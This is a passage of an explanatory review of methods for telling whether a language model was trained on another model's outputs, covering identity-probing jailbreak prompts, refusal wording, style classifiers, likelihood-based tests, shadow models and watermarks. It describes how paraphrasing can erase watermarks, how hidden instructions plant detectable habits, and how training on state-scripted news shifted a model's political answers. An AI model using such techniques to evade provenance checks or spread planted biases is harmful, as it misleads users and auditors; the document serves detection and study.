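The paper interprets the higher scores as a sign of more distillation in the base models. Web leakage is a simpler explanation. A base model hasn't yet been trained to give its own name, so if a prompt looks like the start of a chatbot conversation, the most likely continuation, based on recent web pages, is an answer from ChatGPT. The smallest Qwen base model often called itself GPT, and the researchers give a similar explanation, that models trained on public internet data probably absorb other models' outputs.

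Tuning lowered all five scores, but it should have raised them if the wrong names came mainly from a teacher's answers in the tuning data. The tuning data may still have contained such answers, because developers also teach a model its name at this stage. The base models' scores don't rule out deliberate distillation either, since a developer could add a closed model's answers to the pre-training data. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the training data and see whether the name changes.

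In the paper, Qwen-Max, Alibaba's closed model, referred to Claude in 32% of its strict failures, while the open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. Qwen-Max also tended to answer jailbreak prompts by declining to play a role and then identifying itself as Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers used very similar expressions. The researchers conclude that Qwen-Max "has significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms".

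The evidence for this is stronger than a wrong name alone, because the model also declined the way Claude does. The behavior is also harder to attribute to general web text, which would presumably have affected Alibaba's other models too. But these refusals concern role-play about identity, and a model could copy them and still help with a dangerous chemistry question that Claude would decline. Testing the claim about safety mechanisms requires comparing which harmful requests the two models refuse, which the identity test doesn't do.

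The test can also miss a model known to have been trained on another model's outputs. Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on GPT-generated text, yet Phi-4 mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI, and the test doesn't count either answer as a failure. The researchers infer that Microsoft had carefully edited the data about the model's identity.

### Comparing whole answers

The paper's second measure, response similarity evaluation, doesn't depend on names. The researchers gave a dozen models prompts from three collections: general requests, mathematics problems and ShareGPT. A judge model then rated, from 1 to 5, how similar each answer was to GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and detail.

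| Model | Average similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.240 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.141 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.045 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.898 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 |
| Doubao | 3.720 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 |

On this measure, Qwen-Max resembles GPT-4o almost as closely as an earlier version of GPT-4o does. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on the general requests rose from 3.554 after one pass to 4.222 after three. Copying therefore raises the score, but a model could also score high without copying.

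Other results in the paper suggest that this happens. On the mathematics problems, the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored between 3.243 and 3.783 for similarity to R1. R1 scored 4.679 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, while a later version of OpenAI's o1 scored 4.498. If the score measured lineage, R1 would be more closely related to o1-preview than OpenAI's own later model is, and more closely than the six models trained on R1's answers are to R1.

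The two comparisons use different reference models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The scores may also reflect ability as much as distillation, since strong models could resemble each other by solving the same problems correctly and setting out the solutions in similar ways, while weaker models make different mistakes. On the mathematics problems, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's similarity to GPT-4o was 4.114, well above its overall average.

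A simpler measure, the overlap in two-word sequences, gave a different ranking. It ranked Phi-4 closest to GPT-4o, ahead of the earlier version of GPT-4o, which fits what is known about Phi-4's training. It also ranked DeepSeek-V3 as less similar to GPT-4o than Mistral Large 2 was.

### How refusals begin

Refusals contain stock phrases that researchers can count. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, sent 510 harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests to nine models and recorded how the answers began. The percentages below are shares of all 510 answers, including those in which the model complied.

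| Model | Most common opening | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "I'm sorry" (52%) | "I cannot" or "I can't" (16%) |
| GPT-4o | "I'm really sorry" (26%) | "I'm sorry" (25%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | "I apologize" (58%) | "I'm sorry" (33%) |
| Vicuna-13B | "I'm sorry" (59%) | "As an AI language model" (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | "I cannot" (54%) | "I'm happy to", followed by "However" (14%) |

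Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, began its answers much as GPT-3.5 did. Llama 3, whose developer had not announced any training on a closed model's outputs, usually began differently. This difference would be expected if Vicuna had picked up its openings from ChatGPT, but "I'm sorry" is also the obvious way to decline a request in English.

Vicuna's second phrase, "As an AI language model", may be better evidence. It was typical of ChatGPT in 2023, and Hartford used it to find refusals in ChatGPT's answers. By the time of this study, GPT-3.5 no longer used the full phrase in its refusals, but Vicuna still did, probably because it had learned the phrase from an earlier version of its teacher. A researcher who compares a student only with the current version of its teacher could miss this. Claude 3 also sometimes used the phrase, though, so it doesn't point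 only to OpenAI.

Developers can change how a model words its refusals with very little data. The researchers took 50 of Vicuna-7B's own refusals, edited them to begin with "As an AI language model", and fine-tuned the model on them. The share of answers with that opening rose from 24% to 90%, while the refusal rate rose only from 84.7% to 86.7%. Two models can therefore refuse at similar rates in quite different words, and models that use the same wording can refuse different things.

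Later models have changed the wording of their refusals but still differ in how they refuse. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was more likely than other models to refuse outright, while Claude models usually gave at least some explanation. On questions about chemical risks, OpenAI's models often replied with little more than "I can't help with that". An open model that explains its refusals might have learned to do so from Claude, or its developer might have decided that explanations are more polite.

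### Which requests models refuse

Researchers can compare which prompts models refuse, regardless of how the refusals are worded. *FalseReject* (2025), a paper on reducing unnecessary refusals, measured how often models refused the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the prompts that Claude refused. Both percentages describe the same set of shared refusals, so Claude must have refused about 13% fewer prompts overall than GPT-4.5.

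Overlap depends heavily on how much each model refuses. A model that refuses very little will mostly refuse the worst requests, which nearly every other model refuses too. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 had overlaps above 80% because, according to the researchers, the prompts they refused were largely a subset of those that other models also treated as problematic. Convergent training is enough to explain this. It would be more revealing if a student and its suspected teacher both refused requests that almost no other model refuses, but a single overlap figure mixes unusual refusals with common ones.

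*Default Identities in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of 19 models, reports that four Chinese-developed models refused selectively on political topics, and in similar ways. The models might have learned this from one another's answers, but their developers also work under the same censorship rules, which could produce the pattern without any copying.

When a closed model appears to refuse a request, the provider's screening software may have blocked it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counted these blocks separately from refusals written by the model. Of 7,664 prompts, Claude Opus 5 refused 790, and the software blocked another 794. The benchmarks that supplied the prompts had labeled 517 of those 794 as harmless. Screening software also blocked 146 prompts sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, and 38 and 19 sent to two Gemini models.

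A developer that trains on Opus 5's answers can collect the refusals the model wrote, but blocked requests produce no model answer to learn from. A student model that copied Opus 5 perfectly would therefore refuse about half as often as the public service does. Anyone who compared the two through their public interfaces might wrongly conclude that distillation had removed half of the teacher's caution.

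### Telling models apart by style

Programs can accurately identify a model from its ordinary writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on most of the answers, and it identified the model behind each remaining answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

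Much of the difference lies in word choice. A classifier still achieved 88.9% accuracy after the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words in each answer. Style also persists through translation, since accuracy was 91.8% after another model had translated the answers into Chinese. Code has recognizable styles too. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites work by Bisztray and colleagues in which a classifier identified with 95.4% accuracy which of five models had written a piece of code.

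Sun and colleagues then tested whether a student takes on its teacher's style. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma base models on the ChatGPT conversations in UltraChat. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the fine-tuning data influenced style far more than the base model did.

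A classifier like this might also identify an unknown teacher, though less reliably. Sun and colleagues left one model out of the classifier's training, then had the classifier assign that model's answers to one of the others. When they left out Grok, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This may be because Grok learned from ChatGPT. But the classifier had to choose a model it was trained on, even if none matched well, so it may also have chosen ChatGPT because its style was the most typical of chatbots.

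The method also can't show which model is the teacher. When the researchers left ChatGPT out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which is the student in that pair. The classifier had found a real relationship but reversed the teacher and the student.

*Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) attributed a text to a model family only when three classifiers agreed. The researchers, from the AI-detection company Copyleaks, trained the classifiers to recognize text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI and reached no agreement on nearly all the rest. For Mistral's Mixtral, they attributed 26% to OpenAI and reached no agreement on 65%.

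The DeepSeek result is striking because the classifiers could have rejected all four families. Deliberate distillation could explain it, but so could the OpenAI text that DeepSeek says was on the web pages it collected. The classifiers reached no agreement on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts, even though Phi-4 had learned from GPT's outputs. The lack of a match is therefore poor evidence that a model wasn't trained on a closed model's outputs.

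Shared web text can also affect style. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that a classifier could tell which of five collections of web text used for pre-training a passage came from 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper also found GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 harder to tell apart than other pairs of chat models. Sun and colleagues got a similar result, but their classifier still separated that pair 97.2% of the time, so even if DeepSeek-V3 did learn from OpenAI's text, its writing still differs from GPT-4o's in many ways.

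### Values and political positions

Models from competing companies express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with representative samples of people in five countries. People within each country preferred a wide range of answers, but the models mostly gave answers that reflected secular values and individual self-expression. This held in every language tested except Hindi, where some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

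*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found a similar concentration, with the models close together near the edge of a map of people's values. Large closed models were nearest to optimistic, open-minded people, while smaller open models were more scattered. The scatter is some evidence against the idea that small open models simply inherited their values from closed ones, which should have put them near the closed models on the map. It isn't strong evidence, because smaller models may answer such questions less consistently.

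Models from different companies behave similarly, which makes it difficult to detect the influence of a particular teacher model. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), pairs of models made the same choice 74% of the time on average. Models from the same developer agreed 76.84% of the time, compared with 72.2% for models from different developers. The estimated effect of sharing a developer was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.8). Since even a shared developer makes so little difference, the effect of a shared teacher could easily go unnoticed.

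*CCD-Bench* (2025) offers one suggestive match. It gave 17 models choices between responses associated with different groups of cultures and recorded how often each model favored each group. The researchers then measured the distance between models with a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apart from a possible constant factor, this is

$$\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *p* and *q* are the shares of choices that the two models gave to cultural group *i*. The result is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ.

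The distance between Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 was 0.0032, about the same as between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 (0.0033) and much smaller than between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 (0.0398). Phi-4 is known to have been trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and both it and GPT-4.1 may have acquired the pattern from earlier OpenAI models. Phi-4 is unlikely to have learned from GPT-4.1 itself, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4.1. The developer's country had little to do with the results. DeepSeek was grouped with Anthropic and Meta, and Qwen with OpenAI and Google.

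Comparisons of political positions also depend on the language of the questions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral changes with the prompt's language. Language can also affect practical recommendations. In July 2026, Amplifying asked Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in English and Chinese to choose technology vendors. In English, the three models chose nearly the same ones, and companies that mainly serve China received 0.7% to 1.8% of the choices. In Chinese, those companies' share rose to 19.8% for Claude, 25.8% for Kimi and 30.5% for GLM.

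English web pages could have led Claude, GLM and Kimi to the same vendors without any of them learning from another. Claude's choices changed with the language too, probably because Chinese web pages recommend different companies. Inheritance is also a possible explanation for the agreement in English, since Anthropic's September 2026 accusations covered both Z.ai, which makes GLM, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

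The web can shape political answers in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported on research in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The researchers also trained Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little or none of this material, on 6,400 state-scripted news examples. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. If Claude and a Chinese model give similar answers about Beijing, both may have learned them from the same news articles.

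## Statistical tests that identify a model's teacher

A model's use of another model's name or style is weak evidence of distillation unless the auditor knows how much resemblance to expect without distillation. Statistical tests are meant to estimate that baseline, either from an earlier version of the suspect model or from models the auditor trains for comparison. The teacher's owner can also put a hidden watermark in its outputs and test other models for traces of it.

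### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a test that uses a reference model, meaning an earlier or untuned relative of the suspect. It has four steps:

1. The auditor collects public questions. These proxy prompts stand in for the prompts the developer really used, which are unknown.
2. Several candidate teachers answer them.
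3. The auditor runs each answer through the suspect and the reference model and records the loss under each. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the answer's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. Predictable text has a low loss.
4. The auditor subtracts the suspect's loss from the reference model's loss and averages the result over all prompts. The candidate with the highest average is the likeliest teacher.

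For a prompt *x* and a candidate's answer *y*, the score is therefore

$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_R$ is the loss under the reference model and $\ell_S$ the loss under the suspect. Suppose an auditor tests two candidates and gets these losses:

| Candidate | Loss under the reference model | Loss under the suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Teacher B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

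Teacher A is the better guess because the suspect's later training made A's text much easier for it to predict. A's losses correspond to a typical token probability of 33% under the reference model and 50% under the suspect. For teacher B, the typical probability rose only from 55% to 58%. An auditor who looked only at raw likelihood would pick B, because B's text has the lower loss under the suspect. But B's text was already easy to predict, perhaps because B writes in short, plain sentences.

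The subtraction also helps with web leakage. If the reference is the suspect's own base model, both share the same pre-training, so the effect of any chatbot text in it should largely cancel out. This doesn't work when the reference is an older model with different pre-training data, because a high score may reflect chatbot text that the developer has since collected from the web.

### Results on students with known teachers

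Rawat and colleagues first tried the method on students they had trained themselves. They made each student by fine-tuning one of four small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from two collections of math and reasoning problems, and the researchers tested each student with questions from the collection it hadn't seen. They kept the 19 students whose math scores had improved. They also included Google's Gemma 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher, though none of the students had been trained on its answers.

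The test picked the right teacher for all 19. Simpler methods did much worse:

| Method | Llama 3.3's students | Qwen3's students | GPT-OSS's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in word sequences | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Raw likelihood | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood relative to the reference model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raw likelihood identified the correct teacher for only two of 19 students, while random guessing among the four candidates would get about five right. It must have given higher scores to text that is easy to predict in general, as in the example of teacher B.

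Word overlap probably worked for Llama 3.3 because that model put headings like "## Step 1" in all 200 sampled answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its own marker, "Let's solve this step by step," in only 33%. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) also found shared word sequences unreliable for identifying teachers in summarization, question answering and instruction following. Grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, carried over from teacher to student more reliably. An auditor can look for these patterns in text alone, without token probabilities.

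In another experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the test identified all three teachers after a student had trained on just 32 of their answers, which were its only new training data. The test also worked when the proxy prompts asked for computer code instead of math. But a commercial model's training data would mix a teacher's answers with a great deal of other text, and the experiment doesn't show how diluted the answers can be before the test fails.

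The researchers then tested seven models that other people had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers: the six smaller models that DeepSeek published and s1.1-32B, from academic researchers. They expanded the list of candidate teachers to ten, including Claude, o1 and o3. The test ranked R1 first for all seven models, even though they didn't know the prompts, the filtering or the training settings. This is strong evidence that the test works on R1's students when other people have trained them. It is weaker evidence for other teachers, because R1 shows its full reasoning to anyone who uses it.

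### Missing reasoning and unfamiliar teachers

When Rawat and colleagues gave the test only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, it failed to identify the teacher for any of the seven models. This is probably because most of the text the students had learned from was reasoning. On one set of prompts, R1 wrote an average of about 5,100 words per question, of which only 284 were in the final answer.

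The test works without reasoning text, since it identified Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning. But it seems to require text similar to what the student trained on. This is a serious obstacle in the disputed cases, because companies now hide their models' reasoning. Outsiders who suspect that a laboratory trained on reasoning from Claude or GPT have only final answers or summaries to test with.

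Giving a teacher unusual instructions can also make it harder to identify. When the researchers had Llama 3.3 answer in a heavily customized format before training the students, the test identified the right teacher for only two of the four students. When they showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers so that it imitated their format, the test got three right.

The test's accuracy also depends on the reference model. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama model, the test missed GPT-OSS every time when the reference was an untuned base model, but worked perfectly when it was an earlier tuned Llama model.

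In practice, the auditor has to decide whether any of the candidates taught the suspect, rather than assume that one did. Rawat and colleagues base this decision on the margin between the two highest average scores, which is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 in the example above. If the real teacher is not among the candidates, they should all score about the same and the margin should be small. The auditor therefore needs a threshold above which a margin counts as evidence of distillation.

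The researchers set and tested thresholds in several ways, with the real teacher on the list in half of the trials and removed in the other half:

| Students used to set the threshold | Students used to test it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 laboratory students | The same students | 85.5% |
| All 19 laboratory students | The seven real R1 students | 53.6% |
| Six R1 students | The remaining R1 student | 92.9% |
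| Laboratory students built on three of the base models | Those built on the fourth | 82.9% |
| Laboratory students of two teachers | Those of the third teacher | 60.5% |

The laboratory threshold did little better than chance on the real models. It worked only when the auditor had already seen other models trained on the same teacher's outputs.

This is because some teachers leave a much stronger signal than others. The full procedure names a teacher only if the margin is significantly above the threshold on both sets of prompts and both sets indicate the same teacher. Even with thresholds based on students of the same teachers, it detected only one of Llama 3.3's seven students. Yet when the threshold came from other teachers and the real teacher was missing from the list of candidates, the procedure still named the wrong model as the teacher in five of 19 cases, four of which involved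 students of GPT-OSS.

An auditor testing whether a model was trained on Claude's outputs needs some models known to have learned from Claude, to see how strong a signal to expect. The auditor also needs to include every plausible teacher in the test, because if the real one is left out, the auditor can confidently accuse the wrong one.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the test to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows which model was the teacher. They describe these results as preliminary and say they can't support definite conclusions. The test assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training. Real models may have had several teachers at several stages, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

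The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its preview version, from November 2024, makes a good reference model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the top candidate teacher on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next. Alibaba may have used R1's answers to turn the preview into the final version. The ranking and the dates are consistent with this, but a teacher that wasn't on the list of candidates could have produced a similar result.

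For DeepSeek-R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is older and far smaller than R1. R1's score therefore reflects everything DeepSeek changed between the two, including the pre-training data, so o1 outputs collected from the web could account for some of the match with o1.

The researchers also tested for o1 using its unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. They ran the reference-based test on two versions of each o1 answer, the original and one with each of these characters replaced by a numeric code. If a student has picked up o1's habit, replacing the characters should weaken the match. This happened in four students they had trained on o1's output, with gaps of 0.057 to 0.073 between the two versions. Most models with no known link to o1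 had gaps near zero, though one Gemma model reached 0.037.

DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.937, more than ten times that of any student known to have learned from o1. This is weaker evidence that DeepSeek-R1 learned from o1 than it appears, because the size of the gap depends heavily on the reference model. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was 0.83 with the very old GPT-2 XL as the reference, but 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from its own family. The researchers treat the measure as a cue to combine with other evidence.

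The researchers trust the GPT-OSS results least, because OpenAI has published no suitable earlier model to use as a baseline, and GPT-2 XL is too old and too different to be reliable. With GPT-2 XL as the baseline, the test ranked DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview highest as possible teachers of GPT-OSS, and ranked o1 low. Taken at face value, this would mean that OpenAI's open model learned from two Chinese ones. A simpler possibility is that GPT-OSS learned from o1 or a close relative, and that R1 and QwQ resemble GPT-OSS because they did too. The test would underrate o1 as a teacher because OpenAI hides its original reasoning.

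One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation. The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Training models for comparison

If a suspect model has no usable earlier version, an auditor can train models to compare it with. Chen and Du (2026) call these shadow models in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a base model on a teacher's written reasoning and another 50 on reference answers from elsewhere. Each copy learned from a random half of the same 500 questions.

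The auditor measures how well every copy predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question. For question *i*, this gives one range of values for the distilled copies and another for the independent copies, and the auditor summarizes each as a bell curve. The suspect's value $g_i$ on that question then yields

$$\lambda_i = \log\frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent})}$$

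which is positive if the value is more typical of the distilled copies. A single question says little, because the two curves overlap. In a random pair of one distilled and one independent model, the signal from one question ranked the distilled model higher only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up the values for all 500 questions separated the two groups completely.

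The sum also gives a *p*-value, the chance that an independent model would match the teacher at least this well:

$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1}$$

Here *M* is the number of independent copies and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. An auditor who wanted a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would need to train about 1,000 copies.

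With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, the test flagged every distilled suspect model and no independent ones. It also flagged suspect models trained on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, although their scores fell between those of the other two groups.

Chen and Du list three limits. Training so many copies of a large model is expensive. The questions have to come from the suspect's own training data, so the teacher's owner must know which of its logged requests came from the suspect's developer. And the auditor has to train the copies the same way the developer trained the suspect. Anthropic, which says it has traced millions of requests to particular laboratories, could perhaps identify the developer's requests, but an outside researcher couldn't.

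None of the independent copies in the experiment had learned from a different AI model's reasoning, so the results don't show whether a test for Claude would clear a model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning, for example. In the current disputes, the realistic alternative is often that the model learned from a different teacher.

### Looking inside open-weight models

A model's weights do not by themselves reveal its teacher. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether two models share an origin by comparing their weights. A model's layers contain many interchangeable units, whose order depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. If each unit in one model closely matches the unit in the same position in another, the two models were almost certainly trained from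 the same weights.

The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models. It identified a descendant of Llama 2 even after another 750 billion tokens of training, and it confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was built on Llama 2.

But the researchers explicitly count two models as independent if their only link is that one learned from the other's outputs. If a laboratory trained its own base model and then fine-tuned it on Claude's answers, the resulting model would count as independent of Claude. An auditor can still use the test to identify which base model a suspect model came from, and the test by Rawat and colleagues requires that base model as its reference.

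Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, test for distillation using the student's weights together with answers from the candidate teachers. They generate artificial inputs on which the student is very confident and look for the teacher whose outputs are closest to the student's. The method identified the right teacher for 96% of image generators on average, but only about two-thirds of the time for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When imitating the teacher carried less than half the weight in training, a student was sometimes no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model. The researchers left language models for future work.

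The test in *Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the "mixture of experts" design used in some language models. These models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The researchers suspected that a student would pick up its teacher's way of dividing work among experts. They trained nine pairs of students. In each pair, one student learned from DeepSeek-R1 and the other from similar data that did not come from R1. They then measured which student used its experts more like the teacher did.

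R1 served as a closed teacher in this experiment, so the researchers couldn't observe its experts. They trained a stand-in model on R1's answers to 280 prompts and observed the stand-in's experts instead. This method picked the right student in eight of the nine pairs. The paper reports 94%, an average over four subject areas. When the researchers also used stand-ins for the students, the method needed only text and picked the right student in all nine pairs.

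The test covered only nine pairs and one teacher, and choosing the likelier of two students is much easier than judging a single suspect model. The comparison with other methods is still informative: the jailbreak test, which provokes models into giving a wrong name, failed on every pair because these students had learned from science, code, math and puzzle answers that contained no mention of who wrote them.

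### Marks that survive training

A teacher's owner can make detection much easier by marking the teacher's text before anyone copies it. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens select a pseudorandom share of the vocabulary, called a "green list," for each position. The model slightly favors tokens on that list. If the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, about 25% of the tokens in ordinary text will be green, while marked text will have clearly more. Anyone with the key can detect the mark by counting green tokens, though readers don't notice it.

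Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that students pick up a faint version of their teacher's watermark. They had a Llama 2 chat model write about 100,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. When 5% of the text was marked and they could see the student's token probabilities, a model not trained on marked text would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing such a strong result. The teacher's owner doesn't need to know which answers the student's developer collected, but an owner who does know can get a far stronger result. The *p*-value fell below 10<sup>−30</sup> when a tenth of the text used for testing had also been in the student's training data.

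Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple bound for such tests:

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

where *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, *g* is the average probability that the student produces a green token, and *n* is the number of contexts tested. Suppose *γ* is 25% and the student's average is 27%. With 1,000 contexts, *p* is about 0.45, which means nothing. With 10,000 it is about 0.0003. A weak trace is therefore enough if the owner can query the student often.

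Stronger marks are easier to detect but make the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this loss of quality by using a stand-in student to predict which green tokens a real student would learn most readily, then favoring those tokens. In one comparison on math problems, where the teacher was equally accurate under both schemes, their method gave a *p*-value of 0.01 and ordinary green lists gave 0.09.

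Some watermarks carry over from a teacher's outputs into a student's ordinary text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models and a test in which Llama 3 8B was trained on 40,000 watermarked passages. The detector flagged 79% to 81% of the student's texts, depending on the teacher, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students whose teachers had no watermark.

A poorly chosen watermarking scheme can make a test flag a model that was never trained on the watermarked text. *WaterMax* generates several drafts and keeps the one with the strongest watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that the usual test for traces of training gave a *p*-value of one in a million for a model that had never seen such text. The selected drafts contain many words that are both likely and green, and a model that writes in a similar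 way will predict many of the same words. Ordinary green-list watermarks didn't have this problem.

A distiller can also paraphrase the collected answers before training, which changes the tokens and can erase the mark. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the mark in the teacher's behavior. A hidden instruction made the teacher end its answers with a follow-up question. In a first experiment, a small Qwen student trained on these answers ended 99.6% of its own answers with a question, compared with 5.1% for a student trained on unmarked answers. Neither student received the instruction.

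Results varied more in larger experiments with Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher. Students built on Google's Gemma showed the habit 88.9% as often as the teacher did, compared with 80.9% for OLMo and 45.2% for Qwen. Even when only about a fifth of the training answers had the follow-up question, the students asked such questions more often than normal. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of paraphrasing the users' prompts, but not whether the habit survives when a distiller rewrites the answers.

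Some students of the same teacher picked up its habit of asking a follow-up question much more strongly than others did, so the result is relevant to how behavior transfers as well as to detection. But deciding which requests to refuse is much more complex than asking a follow-up question, so refusal behavior may transfer differently.

Watermarks are now in commercial use. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, reported in August that Anthropic would put invisible marks in Claude's text. According to Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, much of that text carried a mark by November, but the companies keep their detectors and keys private. If Claude's mark survives training, Anthropic could search for it in new open-weight models, but others couldn't verify the result. A positive result also wouldn't show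 whether a model was deliberately distilled from Claude or trained on Claude text that had leaked onto the web.

### What each test requires

Owners can also see their own model's token probabilities. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses these probabilities to test models that handle both images and text, checking whether the teacher gives unusually high probability to the student's outputs. Outsiders can run this test only if the teacher is open-weight.

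| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the teacher | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based (Rawat and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Answers, with reasoning if the student learned from it | An earlier relative of the suspect |
| Shadow models (Chen and Du) | Token probabilities or predicted tokens | Written reasoning | Questions from the suspect's training data, and many trained copies |
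| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights | Detects shared weights, not distillation |
| Artificial inputs (Shi and colleagues) | Weights | Outputs | Tested only on image models |
| Use of experts (Li and colleagues) | Weights or text | Text | A second student for comparison |
| Grammatical patterns (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Text | Text | A list of candidate teachers |
| Green lists (Sander and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) | Token probabilities or text | Marked text and the secret key | The owner marked the text before it was copied |
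| Planted habit (Yang and colleagues) | Text | Knowledge of the habit | The owner planted it before the text was copied |

Independent researchers who suspect that an open-weight model was trained on a closed model's outputs can realistically use the reference-based test or compare the two models' text. The most reliable evidence would come from watermarks and request logs, which only the teacher's owner has.

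### From a teacher's name to its refusals

A correct match doesn't show which behaviors the student learned from the teacher. Rawat and colleagues tested with math and code prompts, none of which called for a refusal. If a developer trained a model on a teacher's math answers but wrote all of its safety training itself, the test would still identify the teacher, even though the refusals didn't come from it. The tests could also miss a teacher that did supply refusals, since a few hundred short ones copied from Claude might be too small a part of a large training set to detect.

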